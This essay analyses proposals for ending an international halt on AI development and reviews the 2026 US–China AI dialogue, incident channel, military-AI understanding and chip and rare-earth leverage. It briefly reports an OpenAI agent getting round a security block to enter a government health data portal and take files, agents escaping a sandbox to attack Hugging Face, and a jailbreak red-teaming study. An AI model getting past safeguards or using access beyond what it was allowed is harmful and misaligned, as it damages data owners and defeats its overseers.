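In a July 2026 paper, Finke looks for a better way to decide when such an agreement should end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveys sets specific criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

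Each obvious condition for ending the halt has a weakness. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident. Accidents with today's models are also weak evidence about much stronger models. If the halt lasted until countries set up a joint global project, a country whose membership was essential could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

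A safety test is more directly relevant, but developers might pass it without making AI safe. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If the first result had been enough to end a halt, governments would have lifted it too soon.

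Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions to a new organisation, which would have five years to propose them while the halt continued. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The member countries would then have to accept the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

The two plans differ in what happens when members disagree. Suppose that after five years the United States believes it can continue safely and China doesn't. The limits would apparently lapse under Finke's plan, because an extension requires agreement, but they would stay under the MIRI draft, because the Council can raise them only by consensus. Finke's plan therefore gives more leverage to the government keener to resume, and the MIRI draft gives more to the more cautious one. A government that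 expected to be outmanoeuvred in five years might refuse to sign at the start.

### Whether a halt only postpones the question

Like other approaches based on avoiding harms, a halt doesn't require governments to agree on a good future, but some of their disagreements would return when they discussed how to end it. Finke's organisation would have to say which effects on society count as catastrophic. Economists can estimate how many people would lose their jobs, but how many is too many is a political choice, as is how much power one company or country may have. If the members made a global AI project a condition for ending the halt, they would also have to agree on who would own it and what its AI should aim for.

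Finke's plan therefore only partly replaces a definition of the good future with a procedure. The new organisation would propose when development is safe enough to resume, and the members would decide whether to accept the proposal. But nobody would be responsible for deciding what a safe superintelligence should be used for. The MIRI draft's stages end with the world building superintelligence safely, and also leave its purpose open.

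Waiting could make that decision easier. If the American lead shrank during the halt, both countries would be less sure of winning a later race and so more willing to share the benefits. They would also have time to consult other countries and their own citizens. But governments tend to put off hard questions when nothing forces them to decide. The Antarctic Treaty's members left mining unsettled for 30 years with little harm, because nobody could profit from it. Companies and armed forces would constantly press the members of an AI halt to resume work. If the members spent all five years on safety tests, they might find AI safe enough to build and still have no agreement on who should control it.

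## The US–China talks of 2026

Most plans to share, jointly build or halt AGI depend on the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, discussed AI each time, and planned a fourth meeting for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They agreed that officials should keep talking about AI's risks and benefits, that each country should be able to warn the other about AI incidents, and that people should take part in major military decisions. Neither government accepted a limit on the AI it may develop.

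### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments had discussed AI before. After President Biden met Xi near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed to hold talks, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares that meeting to "setting up the table", since it produced no joint statement or project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls on AI chips. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, negotiators focused on chips.

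Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, though Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had talked about AI guardrails on television.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first session of the dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, according to China's Commerce Ministry. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but the new dialogue is part of negotiations that also cover tariffs and coal. Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and the two governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set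 up a new AI safety* (2026).

The next session was due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent expected a dialogue in Shenzhen, where the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". The next day, Bessent announced the understanding about military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

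It is unclear whether the officials held their own session. The accounts of the summit in AsiaOne and BigGo Finance mention no such session and no arrangement to share testing methods. The session may have missed its deadline, or Bessent may have counted the summit itself as the November exchange.

### What they agreed and what they left open

The White House and the Chinese government described the September agreement in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ as follows:

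| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". If Xi did agree, his government has not adopted the term. Xinhua's English report of the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), used "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials were still saying "AI" in October and November.

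The two names probably cover the same systems for now, because the Trump administration applies "super intelligence" to all AI. But the difference could cause trouble in a treaty. If the two countries promised to report every serious "super intelligence" incident, an American official would expect reports about ordinary AI, while a Chinese official could argue that no such incident was possible until somebody had built an AI far beyond human abilities.

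The agreement leaves out most of what officials would need to know to use the channel. Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what each government would tell the other. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would be a narrower duty than reporting every serious failure. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

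Even the channel's existence is uncertain. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster's 央视新闻, reports that Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the think tank Asia Society, understood in early October that the channel was already running. A month later, Bessent still said the two sides would create it.

The understanding on military AI is vague too. Bessent told CNBC that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a ship's automatic missile defence, which may have only seconds to fire, but the second might not. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

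Human involvement also guarantees less than it seems to. 央视新闻 describes a CNN report about an American patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because intelligence suggested it was carrying nuclear material. At the last moment, an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. People made every decision, so boarding the ship would still have complied with the Shenzhen understanding.

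### What an incident channel could do

Supporters compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. An AI incident could create a similar danger. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data ran into a security block, found a way into a government health institute's data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials there might well have suspected American spies. A quick warning from Washington could have stopped them from retaliating.

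But the American government would have had nothing to report in June. OpenAI did not notice the break-in until August, and it told Australia on 10 September, according to 央视新闻. An incident channel can be no faster than the companies that supply its information, so it would help to require AI developers to monitor their agents closely and report failures to their own governments within hours. The September agreement does not require this.

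A warning also has to be believable, because a government that had attacked on purpose would have reason to call the attack an accident too. A government telling the truth could release the agent's logs as evidence, but those might reveal how the system worked and what else it had been doing. The same trade-off between transparency and secrecy makes arms inspections difficult, and officials would face it during a crisis, with little time to decide what to release.

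Governments are reluctant to report their own accidents. The Soviet Union did not admit to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires a country to report the time, place and nature of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border. Other countries can detect nuclear fallout even if nobody reports it, but a country whose AI had escaped onto foreign servers might hope that nobody would notice.

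The AI channel will also be useful only if the other side answers. The United States and China already have a telephone link between their defence ministries, but when the Americans shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023 and asked for a call, China's defence minister declined. The AI channel may do better if lower-level officials use it for routine matters. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments should build this habit before they need it.

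### Chips and rare earths

American officials have talked about the US lead in AI at every stage. Trump said in May that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that Xi had been surprised by how well it had done. Bessent called the country the undisputed leader and said China was substantially behind, though its industry was very advanced. In November he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

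Export controls on chips help to protect that lead. The H200, which Bessent calls second-tier, is the most advanced NVIDIA chip that Chinese companies may buy, and they need a licence to buy it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power.

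The United States could offer to relax these controls in return for Chinese promises about AI safety. But it can bargain with the chips only if it is willing to sell them, and Bessent has shown no sign of that. China may not promise much in return either. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators generally expect further controls to push their companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the United States will have less to offer each year.

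China has leverage of its own in rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in cars, missiles and many other machines. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. When it began to require export licences for several of these metals in April 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop production within weeks. In October it announced much broader controls, which it suspended only as part of a truce in which the United States suspended tariffs and some export restrictions. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. They were still arguing about rare earth supplies after Shenzhen.

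China has already used rare earths to win trade concessions, but there is no sign that either country has exchanged chips or metals for a promise about AI. Chips and rare earths could still help enforce such a promise. China could stop issuing rare-earth export licences if the United States broke an AI agreement, and the United States could cut off chips if China broke it. Neither country would need a court or the Security Council. This would work only while each side depended on the other, and both are spending heavily to end that dependence. It would also do little to restrain a country that had already gained a decisive strategic advantage.

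Open models give China another kind of influence. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best systems, so people anywhere can download and run them without asking an American company. The Chinese government can't take back models people have already copied, so those give it no bargaining power, but it could promise to hold back future ones. Bessent said in May that he wanted a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", so the United States would probably value that promise. The leading American companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers, so such a protocol would require more of China, and China could ask for something in return.

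### Whether a lead encourages bargaining

A country that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety work. If American companies lead by about seven months, as Finke estimates, they could stop for three months of safety tests and still be ahead, even if Chinese companies kept going.

Trump drew the opposite conclusion in May. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on "when we are competing with each other". A government that expects to win may believe that any limit helps its rival and expect better terms if it waits.

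Since then, US actions have fit Trump's remark better. The United States has agreed to talk, to exchange warnings and to keep people involved in major military operations, which its commanders would probably want anyway. None of these commitments would reduce its lead, and it has tightened the chip controls that protect that lead. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed strong regulations to control the technology, saying, "I won't allow that."

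China may also think that time is on its side. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators say the Trump administration asked for talks because it feared losing its edge, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. American officials say they are negotiating from a strong lead. Some of this is for domestic audiences, but if each government sincerely expects to gain on the other, each has a reason to put off a serious bargain, even though one of them must be wrong. The argument for an early deal to share power assumes that the two countries roughly agree on the odds, and their public statements give little evidence that they do.

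### The harms both sides recognise

The two governments agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and whether to launch major military operations, and both want to prevent misuse of AI. At the White House, Xi called for joint efforts against misuse and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account of the talks. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated the point about human control a month later, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

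The United States and China will find it easiest to cooperate against people whom neither government supports. Both can keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals while giving up little power, much as the United States and the Soviet Union could both accept a treaty that stopped other countries from getting the bomb. Misuse by governments is much harder to discuss. In Geneva the United States complained about China's own conduct, among other things, and Bessent's remark about cyberattacks shows that this disagreement continues.

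Loss of control is the harm that matters most for AGI, and Chinese state media discuss it openly. In its October programme, CCTV News (央视新闻) compared the threat from AI with that from nuclear weapons and added that some people consider AI the greater challenge. It also told viewers how OpenAI's agents had escaped from their sandbox in July and attacked Hugging Face.

The television programme suggests that Chinese diplomats are free to raise the subject, because the state broadcaster is unlikely to air a warning that they could not repeat. It does not commit the Chinese government to anything, however. The September agreement mentions only "risks", which could mean anything from extinction to faulty customer service. To turn the overlap into a definition by harms, the two governments would have to list the events they meant.

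### Whether either side described a good outcome

The only word in the agreed text about what the two governments hope for is "benefits". Neither version names a benefit or mentions who should receive it.

Chinese officials have described a good outcome in their own statements. Wang wants AI to promote "common prosperity" and "common security". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson on "AI for good and for all". On 16 November another spokesperson was asked about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that countries should not form closed circles, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian. Her reply sounds like the principle governments adopted for the deep seabed, but it comes with no duty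 to share anything. Trump has been more specific about benefits, mentioning new medical cures, but he did not say how other countries would get them.

The two governments also disagree about who should decide. Wang wants them to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", and China wants the UN to be the main place for global AI governance. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would presumably see a reason to stop the dialogue if it began to work out a shared goal or a procedure for choosing one.

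### Whether the talks can work without trust

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks rival countries can cooperate to prevent an AI takeover. He told CCTV News that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. His argument implies that a shared interest matters more to a pact than trust.

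Hinton is probably right that the interest is shared, but the nuclear comparison leaves out a difficulty. Both Cold War governments knew that launching their own missiles would be a disaster, but a government can believe that an AI takeover would be terrible and still think its own project is safe. It would then see the danger as a reason to stop its rival, and would agree to stop its own project only if the rival wouldn't stop otherwise.

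Other specialists expect less. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, found the promise of the new channels uncertain after the May summit. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the September meeting started the AI dialogue but left technology competition and Taiwan unresolved.

The talks could also backfire. Sharing testing methods would reveal something about which abilities each side looks for and how well it can detect them. A developer that knew its rival's tests could train a model to pass them. A government might also point to the dialogue as proof that it was dealing with the danger, and so face less pressure to accept real limits. And if one side used the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, the other would be less likely to believe the next warning, even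 a true one.

China has broken off security talks over other disputes before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The AI dialogue may be even more vulnerable to such disputes because it is part of the trade negotiations. This arrangement has some advantages, since Bessent and He meet often and can offer each other things that safety officials can't. But the AI talks could stop if the trade truce collapses. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and its future appeared to depend on the Miami summit.
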